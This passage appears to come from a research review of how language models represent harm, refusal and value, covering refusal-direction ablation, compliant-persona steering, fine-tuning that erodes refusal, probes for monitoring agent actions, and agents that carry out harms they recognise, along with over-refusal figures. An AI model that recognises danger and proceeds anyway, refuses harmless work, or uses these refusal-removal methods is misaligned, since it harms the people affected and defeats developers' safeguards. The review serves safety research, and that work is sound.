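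Refusal in this model thus depends on a narrow cue for harm and makes little use of the model's moral judgement. Removing the refusal direction also left its moral judgements almost unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, appears to draw on broader moral content when it refuses. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and in GPT-OSS-20B the model's own written reasoning could cause or prevent a refusal.

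This history makes it more likely that refusal is separate because developers train it separately. If so, the separation tells us little about agents trained on a single reward.

### Training the two signals to move together

If training produced the gap between recognising harm and refusing, more training might close it. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) attempts this. Chua and colleagues found that requests that get past a model's safeguards lower the harm signal, the refusal signal or both before the reply begins, though the harm signal often returns while the model is writing.

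Their method penalises a model whenever either signal is too weak on a harmful request. Write $p_{\text{harm}}$ for the cosine between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the cosine between the activations at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

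where $m$ is the level that both should reach. Suppose $m = 0.5$, and a request gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The model has recognised the harm but is barely inclined to refuse. The penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the model pays a penalty for any positive value of either cosine. HARC applies the same rules to activations during the first 32 tokens of the reply, which gives the model a second chance to react.

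The model learns to raise both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. This training aligned the two directions more closely, although no term in the formula directly links the signals. HARC also trains the model on the wording of refusals and keeps its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The comparison below includes ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. Each attack figure is an average over four kinds of attempt to get past the safeguards. The last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

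| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, whereas HARC made their refusals more selective. The coupling may not explain all of this difference, because the ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that preserves replies to harmless requests. On a second test of over-refusal, the HARC version of Llama was slightly worse than the original, at 8.1 percent compared with 7.4 percent.

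HARC depends on a harm signal that the model already has. For one kind of disguised request, which the models represented as nearly harmless, the requests' success rate in Llama fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Still, the results show that the separation between recognition and refusal isn't fixed in these networks, since fairly light fine-tuning can bring the two closer together.

### Refusal and persona

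A model may also form a refusal signal that doesn't affect its reply. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a compliant persona, a character that does whatever the user asks. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so the steering didn't simply cancel the refusal signal.

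Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer hardly helped, leaving Llama's refusal rate at 2.6 percent. Adding it at one later layer raised the rate to 42.8 percent, and at two later layers to 65.5 percent. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal, at the stage where the refusal affects the model's words.

When they added the persona direction at one layer and removed it two layers later, refusals recovered to 85.9 percent in Llama and 75.7 percent in Qwen. When they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, Llama's refusals recovered to 96.8 percent, while removing a random direction had no effect. This higher figure is weaker evidence because removing the direction at that layer mostly undoes the steering.

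Llama refused less after steering, but only 42 percent of its replies complied and 56 percent were incoherent or only partly formed, so the steering had damaged more than refusal. The experiments support some influence of persona on refusal, but the many failed replies make the size of that influence hard to judge.

### Judging and withholding

The best-supported separation in these models is between recognising that a request is harmful and refusing to answer it. This is more like the difference between perception and action than the difference between punishment and reward. Removing a refusal direction seems to stop the model from refusing, but the model can still recognise the harm. Benzodiazepines are therefore a closer comparison than dopamine and serotonin, because they probably weaken the suppression of behaviour and not the aversion itself.

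The evidence bears most directly on the fifth hypothesis, that a punishment signal promotes holding back even when that is the wrong response. The harmfulness direction doesn't fit this hypothesis, because it leads to refusal when a user makes a request but to "Certainly" when the user asks whether the request is harmful. The refusal direction fits better, because it pushes towards "No" even when "No" is wrong. But saying "No" is itself an answer, so reply inversion is a weaker test than the button task, in which people either acted or held still. These studies also didn't look for a reward signal that promotes acting, which is the other half of the hypothesis.

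The evidence for the third hypothesis is indirect. If damage stops a model from refusing but leaves its moral judgements intact, that shows a single dissociation, between withholding and judging. The hypothesis concerns avoidance and pursuit, so it also depends on whether the same damage leaves the model's general ability intact, and whether some other damage impairs general ability but leaves refusal intact.

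These studies leave the first hypothesis, two-channel coding, untested because they all compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and a harmless request is closer to neutral than to good. A network with a single axis from bad to good would also have a direction that separates the two. A test would need requests likely to bring both a large benefit and a serious harm, and a measure of how the model represents the benefit.

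The second hypothesis, mutual inhibition, also remains untested because nobody measured a reward signal that the harm signal might lower. Nobody looked for a rebound, the fourth hypothesis, either. Researchers could do so by sending a model several harmful requests followed by neutral ones.

Even a direction that cleanly tracks harmfulness might have little to do with value. During training, a model can earn as high a reward for refusing a harmful request as for answering a harmless one well. A harmful request would then put the model in no worse a state than a harmless one, and the direction would represent which response is appropriate.

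## Whether harm avoidance can be separated from task ability

Most of the evidence on whether refusal can be separated from task ability comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal even when the examples are harmless.

### Safety and usefulness in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case against separation in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they subtracted the weights of the base model, trained only to predict text, from those of its aligned version, which developers had also trained to be helpful and harmless. They ranked the directions of this difference by how much of the change lay along each. If safety has its own directions in the weights, some of them should be near the top. Since alignment training also teaches a model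 to follow instructions, they repeated the analysis with base models that they had further trained only on safe replies.

Next they fine-tuned the models on maths problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of each change that lay along the top directions. Changes from training on harmful replies were no more concentrated along these directions than changes from training on maths. But for both kinds of training, changes along the top directions had more effect than changes along random ones.

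Fine-tuning on a mixture of 80 percent maths and 20 percent harmful examples gave the same result. In the smallest Qwen model, full fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 47 to 60 percent and a 1-to-5 harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping only the part of the weight change in the top half of the alignment directions gave 55 percent and 1.80, while keeping a random half gave 52 percent and 1.68. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed the top directions from the weight change, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together, so they couldn't filter out the harm without losing maths accuracy.

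These experiments measure where new learning has its effect, but they don't identify which weights an aligned model uses when it refuses. Half of all directions is also a very large region to search for a small mechanism.

### An overlap measure and what it misses

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations. For each set of prompts, they found the main directions along which the activations lay, and measured the overlap between two such sets of directions as

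$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

The columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the main directions for the two sets of prompts, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions in each. Every direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other.

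Suppose harmful prompts mainly use directions 1 and 2 of a 256-dimensional layer, and maths prompts mainly use directions 1 and 3. The four squared cosines between them are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the overlap is 1/2. Two random pairs of directions would have an expected overlap of 2/256, or about 0.008.

Ponkshe and colleagues used 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. For every pair of datasets, the activated regions overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts, and the researchers concluded that harmful and useful prompts do not activate distinct linear regions.

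This can be true even though other researchers have found clean directions for harmfulness and refusal. One reason is that the measure ignores sign. Suppose every harmful prompt has an activation of 3 along some direction and every maths prompt has −3. Both sets lie on the same line, so their overlap is 1, but a probe could tell them apart perfectly.

A direction can also be too small to affect the score. The measure keeps only enough directions to account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. Suppose ten directions for topic and grammar each contribute 100 to that total, and a direction for harmfulness contributes 1. Harmfulness then makes up about 0.1 percent of the total, so even a threshold of 99 percent leaves it out, although the network could still use it to decide whether to refuse.

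So one readable direction can exist inside a subspace that serves many purposes. The overlap results count against a different claim, that there is a large region used only for harmful prompts. Testing whether the one direction can be changed without damaging anything else requires intervention. Steering in *Death by a Thousand Directions* reduced usefulness only slightly, which favours separation.

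### Do safety regions agree?

Other researchers look for safety regions, the sets of weights, neurons or layers that matter most for safe behaviour. If a region is a fixed part of the model, researchers should find roughly the same region whichever harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with ten sets of requests and several published methods, mainly on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

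Their score is the number of components that appear in all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one. They recalculated it after removing the components that the same method identified as important for ordinary requests. The ranges below cover different models and settings.

| Method | Components selected | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after removing components important for ordinary requests |
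|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights added during fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the results of another method, which selects whole layers. They conclude that current techniques don't reliably find a stable safety region, and leave open whether the techniques are at fault or no such region exists.

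The scores in the third column are less bad than they look, because with ten regions the score can be low even when any two overlap heavily. If each region has 1,000 neurons, of which 800 are common to all ten and 200 appear in that region only, the score is 800/(800 + 2,000) = 0.29, although any two regions share 80 percent of their neurons.

The drop in the last column is more of a problem for separation. If 600 of those 800 common neurons also matter for ordinary requests, removing them leaves 200/(200 + 2,000) = 0.09. Such a drop suggests that many of the neurons common to the ten datasets handle requests in general. That would make sense, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

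Some of the disagreement may also come from networks having different detectors for different harms. When each dataset covered a single category, such as drugs or cybercrime, the SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more for categories with similar meanings, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

### Learning a task without disturbing refusal

Ponkshe and colleagues describe what fine-tuning does when nothing restricts it. It might be possible to teach a model the same task by another route. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first find a small subspace that governs refusal in an aligned model. They then freeze the model and train small modules that edit its activations, with the loss

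$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert P(\tilde h - h) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the activations before and after the edit, $P$ keeps only the part inside the refusal subspace, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose refusal is the first of two coordinates. An edit of (3, 4) then has a penalty of $9\lambda$, while an edit of (0, 5), which is just as long, has none.

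Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data for maths, medicine or general instructions. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the model complied with 35 to 37 percent of the harmful requests in one standard test. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 3.5 to 4.8 percent, and its accuracy on the new task was about 2 points lower.

RefusalGuard and LoRA differ in more than the penalty, so comparing RefusalGuard runs at different values of $\lambda$ is more informative. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 41 to 12 percent, while task performance fell only from 78.1 to 77.2 percent. At $\lambda = 0.5$, attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time, the same as before fine-tuning, and task performance was 74.9 percent.

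This partly answers Ponkshe and colleagues. Without the penalty, training interfered with refusal. By the end of one run, the part of the training-driven change inside the refusal subspace was 46 percent as long as the whole change. With the penalty, it was 20 percent as long, and the model still learned most of the task. The entanglement therefore seems to come partly from how models are ordinarily trained.

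The loss in task performance was larger in a harsher test, in which Asif and Amiri fine-tuned the same Llama model on ten harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 0.85 percent of the time after RefusalGuard, compared with 70.5 percent after LoRA, but maths accuracy was also lower, at 67 percent compared with 76 percent. Protecting a random subspace of the same size would be a useful control, since any restriction on training might preserve some of the old behaviour. The method protects refusal, which may be separate from the model's recognition of harm.

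### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers can also separate the two goals in the training signal. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 2023 method, uses one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is. As in other constrained reinforcement learning, the chat model then learns from a weighted combination of the two scores, so it doesn't have to represent helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

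Neither Ponkshe and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared a model trained on two scores with one trained on a single score. To test the difference directly, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on two scores with an adjustable weight between them and the other on a fixed sum of those scores. They could then remove the harm signal from each copy and see which kept more of its task ability. A difference in refusal rates alone wouldn't settle the question, because a network with one internal axis can also refuse more or less often.

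### Agents that learn tasks and stop refusing

For an agent that browses the web or runs code, ability and harm are harder to pull apart, because a more capable agent is also more capable of completing a harmful task. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. In every model they tested, fine-tuning increased the share of harmful tasks completed. These four cases show how differently that can happen:

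| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

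On web tasks, Qwen refused more often after fine-tuning but did four times as much harm. Before fine-tuning, it had neither refused nor completed most of the harmful tasks, so the increase probably reflects better web skills and is weak evidence about harm avoidance.

Llama's results on code are closer to a dissociation. Its success on ordinary tasks didn't change, yet it refused less often and completed more of the harmful tasks. But the ordinary and harmful tasks came from different benchmarks, so Llama may have gained skills that only the harmful ones required.

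Refusal was also easy to bring back. When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama agent begin every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. They then had a language model propose other openings and kept those that did best on both refusing harmful tasks and completing ordinary ones. Across models, the chosen openings raised refusal of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3 points and reduced success on ordinary tasks by only 1.8. Each agent's opening was the same for every task, so it couldn't by itself indicate which tasks were harmful. The agents must still have been able to distinguish them, even though fine-tuning had largely stopped them from acting on the difference.

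### Answering STOP and carrying on

An agent may also need to stop partway through an innocent request. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 scenarios in which the danger is apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks the agent to make a spa booking for Mei Lin. One screen gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another has a note that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each scenario has a safe version that differs in one fact. In the safe version of this one, the water is 32 °C.

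The general-purpose open-weight models and the flagship models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi carried out 17.5 to 91.6 percent of the harms, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before acting. They completed 91.8 to 99.6 percent of the safe twins. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger, they carried out 1.1 to 22.0 percent of the harms.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and went ahead. They showed the models all the relevant screens at once and asked them to answer PROCEED or STOP. Three configurations with reasoning switched on answered STOP for 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of the safe ones. In the actual tasks, these three carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harms, and they had answered STOP for 81 to 89 percent of those.

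That last range sounds like a complete disconnection between judgement and action, but it mostly reflects how often the models answered STOP. A model that answers STOP to nearly everything harmful will have answered STOP to most of the harms it commits. Comparing the two answers is more informative:

| Model, reasoning switched on | All harmful tasks carried out | Carried out where the answer was STOP | Carried out where the answer was PROCEED |
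|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51% | 48% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1017 build | 18% | 16% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45% | 40% | 84% |

The last column rests on only 12 to 45 tasks per model, but in all three the judgement and the action were clearly related.

The two situations also make different demands on memory. During a task, an agent has access to the current screen, the two before it, and a record of its earlier replies and actions, but not its earlier reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before it confirmed a booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations from 75.9 to 64.4 percent with reasoning on, and from 91.8 to 86.4 percent with reasoning off.

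Asking the agent directly whether to proceed helped far more when the fact about the person was on screen. With reasoning on, harmful confirmations then fell from 64 to 37 percent. Asking made little difference when the agent had read the fact several screens earlier, in an email. Forgetting therefore explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because more than a third of the harmful bookings went through even with the fact on screen and the question asked. In 81 to 87 percent of the harmful runs by the 1017 build, the model had written down the conflict in its reasoning before confirming, though written reasoning may not reflect what drives an action.

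To test whether the problem was specific to harm, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with ordinary ones, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning broke 92.6 percent of the ordinary limits and 52.6 percent of the safety limits. When the user stated the limit, those rates fell to 38.5 and 1.5 percent. The model gave safety extra weight in both cases, but it had trouble acting on any fact from the screen. Because this weakness is general, SEAM is poor evidence that models have a specific difficulty acting on harm they recognise.

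The newest proprietary models did much better, but they left some of the safe twins unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort carried out none of the harms and completed 78.4 percent of the safe twins. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort carried out 3.6 percent of the harms and completed 83.6 percent of the safe twins. Opus 5.5 named a risk in 90.3 percent of the harmful runs and 16.0 percent of the safe ones, so it wasn't stopping at random. Its remaining mistakes are mostly excess caution. That could come from a cautious threshold in a separate avoidance system or from a single judgement about whether to continue, and it isn't possible to tell which from behaviour alone.

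### Probes on the record of an agent's actions

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) study the activations of a model that reads the record of an agent's actions. They distinguish harmful content, which is visible in the text, from unsafe tool use, which depends on context. For example, paying an invoice is unsafe if the user only asked the agent to review it.

Jiao and Anderson first studied guard models such as Llama Guard 3. For unsafe tool use, they compared pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool the agent had called. The guards' verdicts were no better than chance, but a direction in their activations scored the unsafe record higher in up to 94 percent of pairs. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent hadn't called, the score along that direction barely changed, as it should.

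In general-purpose models, the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly at right angles. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because when directions for the same kind of harm were estimated from separate halves of the data, their cosine similarities were as high as 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. A monitor trained on harmful content could therefore miss much unsafe tool use.

Linear probes that covered both kinds scored 80.7 out of 100 on average with a Qwen model, compared with 62.3 for the best guard. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. Most of this lead depended on training with examples from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of training, the probes scored 62.6 with Qwen and 58.3 with Llama, compared with 61.1 for the best guard, while more elaborate readouts still scored slightly higher than the guard.

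The probed model isn't the one acting, so these results show that the record contains readable evidence of harm. They don't show that the agent represented the harm when it acted, or how that representation related to its pursuit of the task. To test the agent itself, researchers could run an open-weight agent on SEAM's twins, record its activations as it reaches the confirmation screen, find a direction that distinguishes the harmful version from the safe one, and remove that direction. If harmful bookings rose while the agent still completed the safe twins, avoidance would depend on something that ordinary task completion doesn't need. Completing the dissociation would take a second intervention that stops the agent from finishing safe bookings but leaves it able to reject a dangerous one when asked.

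## Positive and negative value inside language models

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), published at ICML as *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, comes closest to directly testing single-axis coding in a language model. It compared outcomes that raised a model's own reward with outcomes that lowered it, whereas the refusal studies compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

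### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

At each step, the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, received its position and the emoji on the four neighbouring tiles as text, with no picture of the maze, and output N, E, S or W. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a penalty, and a third marked the ordinary path and brought a very small penalty per step. Han and colleagues chose emoji without good or bad associations, and their results held when they moved the rewards to different emoji.

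After training, the reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when the baseline was all other runs, and they were still opposed when the baseline was only the path runs. But the averages for the reward, punishment and path runs form more of a triangle than a straight line, with the path average between the other two but off to one side. The offset might come from something specific to path runs, or from a second quantity.

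davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, a public replication, used rewards of +20, −10 and −0.1 per step. It reports these cosines between the reward and punishment vectors in the models' late layers:

| Model | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, later in training | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't master the maze | +0.09 |

The opposition in Qwen3-14B developed as the model learned the maze. But if these vectors also use all other runs as the baseline, the final figures can't show that there is only one axis. With that baseline, three unrelated groups of activations of equal length and at right angles to each other would give −0.5, and two clean channels would give −0.8. So the evidence for a single axis comes from the original comparison with path runs.

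Steering with the punishment and reward vectors also had opposite effects. According to Williams, adding the punishment vector gave the model's answers a more negative tone, lowered its confidence in them and made it refuse more requests. On maths problems, the model got stuck in loops of announcing a mistake and starting again. Adding the reward vector did the reverse. Both a single axis and two channels that push behaviour in opposite directions would predict this pattern.

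The vectors had the same effects on models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training connected the maze's outcomes to an existing axis. They call this axis functional welfare, describe it as an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals, and make no claim about experience. They found similar effects in models that had only learned to predict text, and most of the effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer.

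This makes the maze less direct evidence about agents trained from scratch. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about success and failure, and may connect a new reward to a distinction it learned there. The agent in CoinRun started with no such distinction. The comparison also used runs that ended well, badly or neutrally, so it lacked the mixed case that best shows whether value is represented on one axis or in two channels. A maze in which the model had to cross a punished tile to reach a rewarded one would provide that case.

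### Emotion concepts and expected success

Han and colleagues compared their axis with how models represent emotions, building on work at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). According to Williams, the Anthropic researchers collected short stories about each of 171 emotions and recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read them. They made a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activations for the other emotions from the average for that emotion, then found the direction along which the 171 vectors varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The direction with the next-largest variation correlated modestly with arousal.

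That looks like a single axis from bad to good, but the same analysis would give this result if the model represented good and bad separately. Suppose it computes one number for good, $g$, and another for bad, $b$:

| Emotion | $g$ | $b$ | $g-b$ | $g+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Terror | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Contentment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gloom | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

These four points vary most along $g-b$, which a researcher would call valence. The remaining variation lies along $g+b$, which looks like arousal. Researchers would learn more from a story that is intensely happy and sad at once, such as one about a parent watching a child leave home, but they would have to compare it with an equally intense story that is neither.

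The maze axis had a cosine of only 0.12 with this valence direction. About 1.4 percent of the axis's squared length lay along that direction, so most of the axis must represent something else. Still, the reward vector fell on the pleasant side and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, which wasn't true of vectors from the untrained model.

Expected success is a good candidate. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction for it in Qwen3-8B from conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and each attempt gets +1 or −1. They took the next paragraph the model wrote after finding the rule, and subtracted the activations before the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule from those after it. On competition maths problems, the model backtracked more when steered towards low value and less when steered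 towards high value.

They also tested whether training on preferences changes this value, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In 50 models trained to pick a certain word from a list, that word had the highest value of the options in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest value in 27.3 percent of trials, up from 21.9 percent. The effects carried over to unrelated work. Models wrote fewer comments in their code when they had to use their preferred word in it, and more when they had to use the avoided one.

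Preference and avoidance moved the same measure in opposite directions. This supports a single axis less than it seems to, because Jiang and colleagues measured only one direction and would have missed a separate signal for the avoided word. The measure also doesn't seem to represent how attractive an option is, because raising the value of an option where it appeared in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often.

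### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value in individual neurons, meaning single entries in the list of activations. They trained a small network to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer a problem correctly, scoring a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They then removed the inputs to which this network gave the least weight. Its accuracy hardly fell even when it used less than 1 percent of the neurons, and they call the neurons it still used "value neurons".

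To test whether the model needs these neurons, they set the top 1 percent in one layer to zero. They did this for each of four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. In one of these layers they also tried other tasks:

| Task | Intact model | Value neurons set to zero |
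|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School maths | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, PopQA | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, EntityQuestions | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The damage was selective, but it may not have come from disrupting a representation of value. Reasoning takes many steps, so a small disturbance at each step could ruin a long solution and leave a short factual answer intact. Xu and colleagues also warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such neurons could be disruptive whatever they represent. They describe the tests as preliminary.

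They named a second group of neurons after dopamine cells because its activity predicts changes in the chance of success. To measure these changes, they cut a solution into paragraphs, had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it got the right answer. Ignoring discounting, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 over a paragraph gives a prediction error of +0.5, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives −0.7. Again, a small share of the neurons was enough to predict the errors.

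In the published examples, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found an important step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. A neuron that rises for good surprises and falls for bad ones represents both with a single signed number. These activations can be negative, which avoids the problem dopamine cells have in signalling bad surprises by pausing their firing.

The study by Xu and colleagues leaves open whether gains and losses use different neurons. They trained one predictor on positive and negative errors together, so they were looking for neurons that help predict a signed number. A fairer test would train one predictor on improvements and another on setbacks, then compare the neurons each relies on. The worst outcome was also only a missing reward, so the results, like those for the striatal cells that represent the low end of a range of rewards, may not carry over to punishment.

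### Pain and pleasure in a choice between numbers

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) studies a game in which Gemma-2-9B-it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In some versions the prompt adds that choosing 3 will cause a momentary feeling of pain, and in others that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. The prompts give the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words. Without these additions, the model reliably chose 3. It almost never chose 3 when told that 3 would cause pain, and it often chose 2 when told that 2 would bring pleasure.

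A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly in the first two layers. It may have relied on wording, since one kind of prompt contains the word "pain" and the other the word "pleasure", and a classifier that only counted words and word pairs also did well. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, so they don't claim that it would work on new ones. They could also read the stated intensity from the activations, most clearly in the middle and later layers of the 16 they examined (the model has 42).

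They then steered the model along the average for pleasure minus the average for pain. This changed its preference between 2 and 3, most strongly at the output of the attention step in the fifteenth layer. Attention combines information from different parts of the prompt, using several units called heads in parallel. When the researchers replaced or removed the output of single heads, they found that the effect was spread over many heads. They saw no sign of one head for pain and another for pleasure, but testing single heads could miss separate channels that each use several heads.

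The game has another drawback as a test of opposed values. The steering direction runs between a prompt that attaches pain to 3 and one that attaches pleasure to 2, and both favour choosing 2. The direction may also reflect which number the prompt singles out. Attaching pain in one prompt and pleasure in the other to the same number would remove this confound, and attaching both to that number in a single prompt would show whether the model represents them separately. The version with neither could serve as the neutral baseline.

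### A pain direction in 25 models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain without assuming that pleasure is its opposite. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, along with controls such as fear, anger, bad news and harmless bodily sensations. In 25 models from five families, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average activation for pain. This direction separated pain from the controls in every model, including models that had only learned to predict text.

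How distinct the pain direction looks depends on the baseline. The original version, which subtracts pooled controls, had an average cosine of 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured all the directions from neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The pooled controls contain fear and negative emotion, so subtracting them removes much of what pain shares with other bad states.

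Tagliabue and colleagues also found that reversing the direction produced a mixture of calm and concerned replies, and they argue that pain has no clear opposite. This result is weak evidence against a single axis running from bad to good. Their steering vector had already lost much of the general badness, so reversing it shouldn't produce pleasure even in a model that has such an axis.

The models' activations also depended on who was harmed. In short conversations, insults, repeated rejection and other mistreatment of the model raised the pain reading to 0.43 standard deviations above average. A user's suffering lowered it to 0.60 below average, but produced higher readings for fear and negative emotion than mistreatment of the model did. Threats to shut the model down scored high on fear (0.70) and lower on pain (0.23). At least some kinds of bad outcome therefore have partly different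 directions, much as saws and enemies did in CoinRun.

Word associations account for some of this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, regardless of the sentence it is in. On the more natural set of sentences, the embeddings separated pain fairly well from everyday statements but only weakly from intense pleasant experiences. The language models did better on both comparisons. Tagliabue and colleagues found that embeddings didn't reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and harm to the user.

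*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared pain directions built from first-person and third-person sentences in three models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.63 to 0.73, so most of what they encode is pain regardless of who feels it. The direction still responded to harm aimed at the model, though that test used only 20 sentences. Adding the direction to the models' activations did not produce reports of being in pain.

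Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models to stop automatically denying pain, then steered them in behavioural tests. Without steering, the models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in at most 5 percent of trials. With steering, they pressed them in 51 to 94 percent of trials, even when the button offered no relief. Steering barely changed the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions. Tagliabue and colleagues think the steering disrupted harm avoidance more than it motivated escape.

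An opponent model would predict the reverse, since a punishment signal should make an agent more careful. The result resembles half of a double dissociation, because harm avoidance fails while knowledge survives. But a model that lost the ability to avoid harm should be indifferent to it and choose a harmful deletion over a harmless one about half the time. When told to choose between the two, the steered 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful one 94 percent of the time. Steering also made models describe themselves as worthless failures or bad people, so it may have made them act like a character who does harm.

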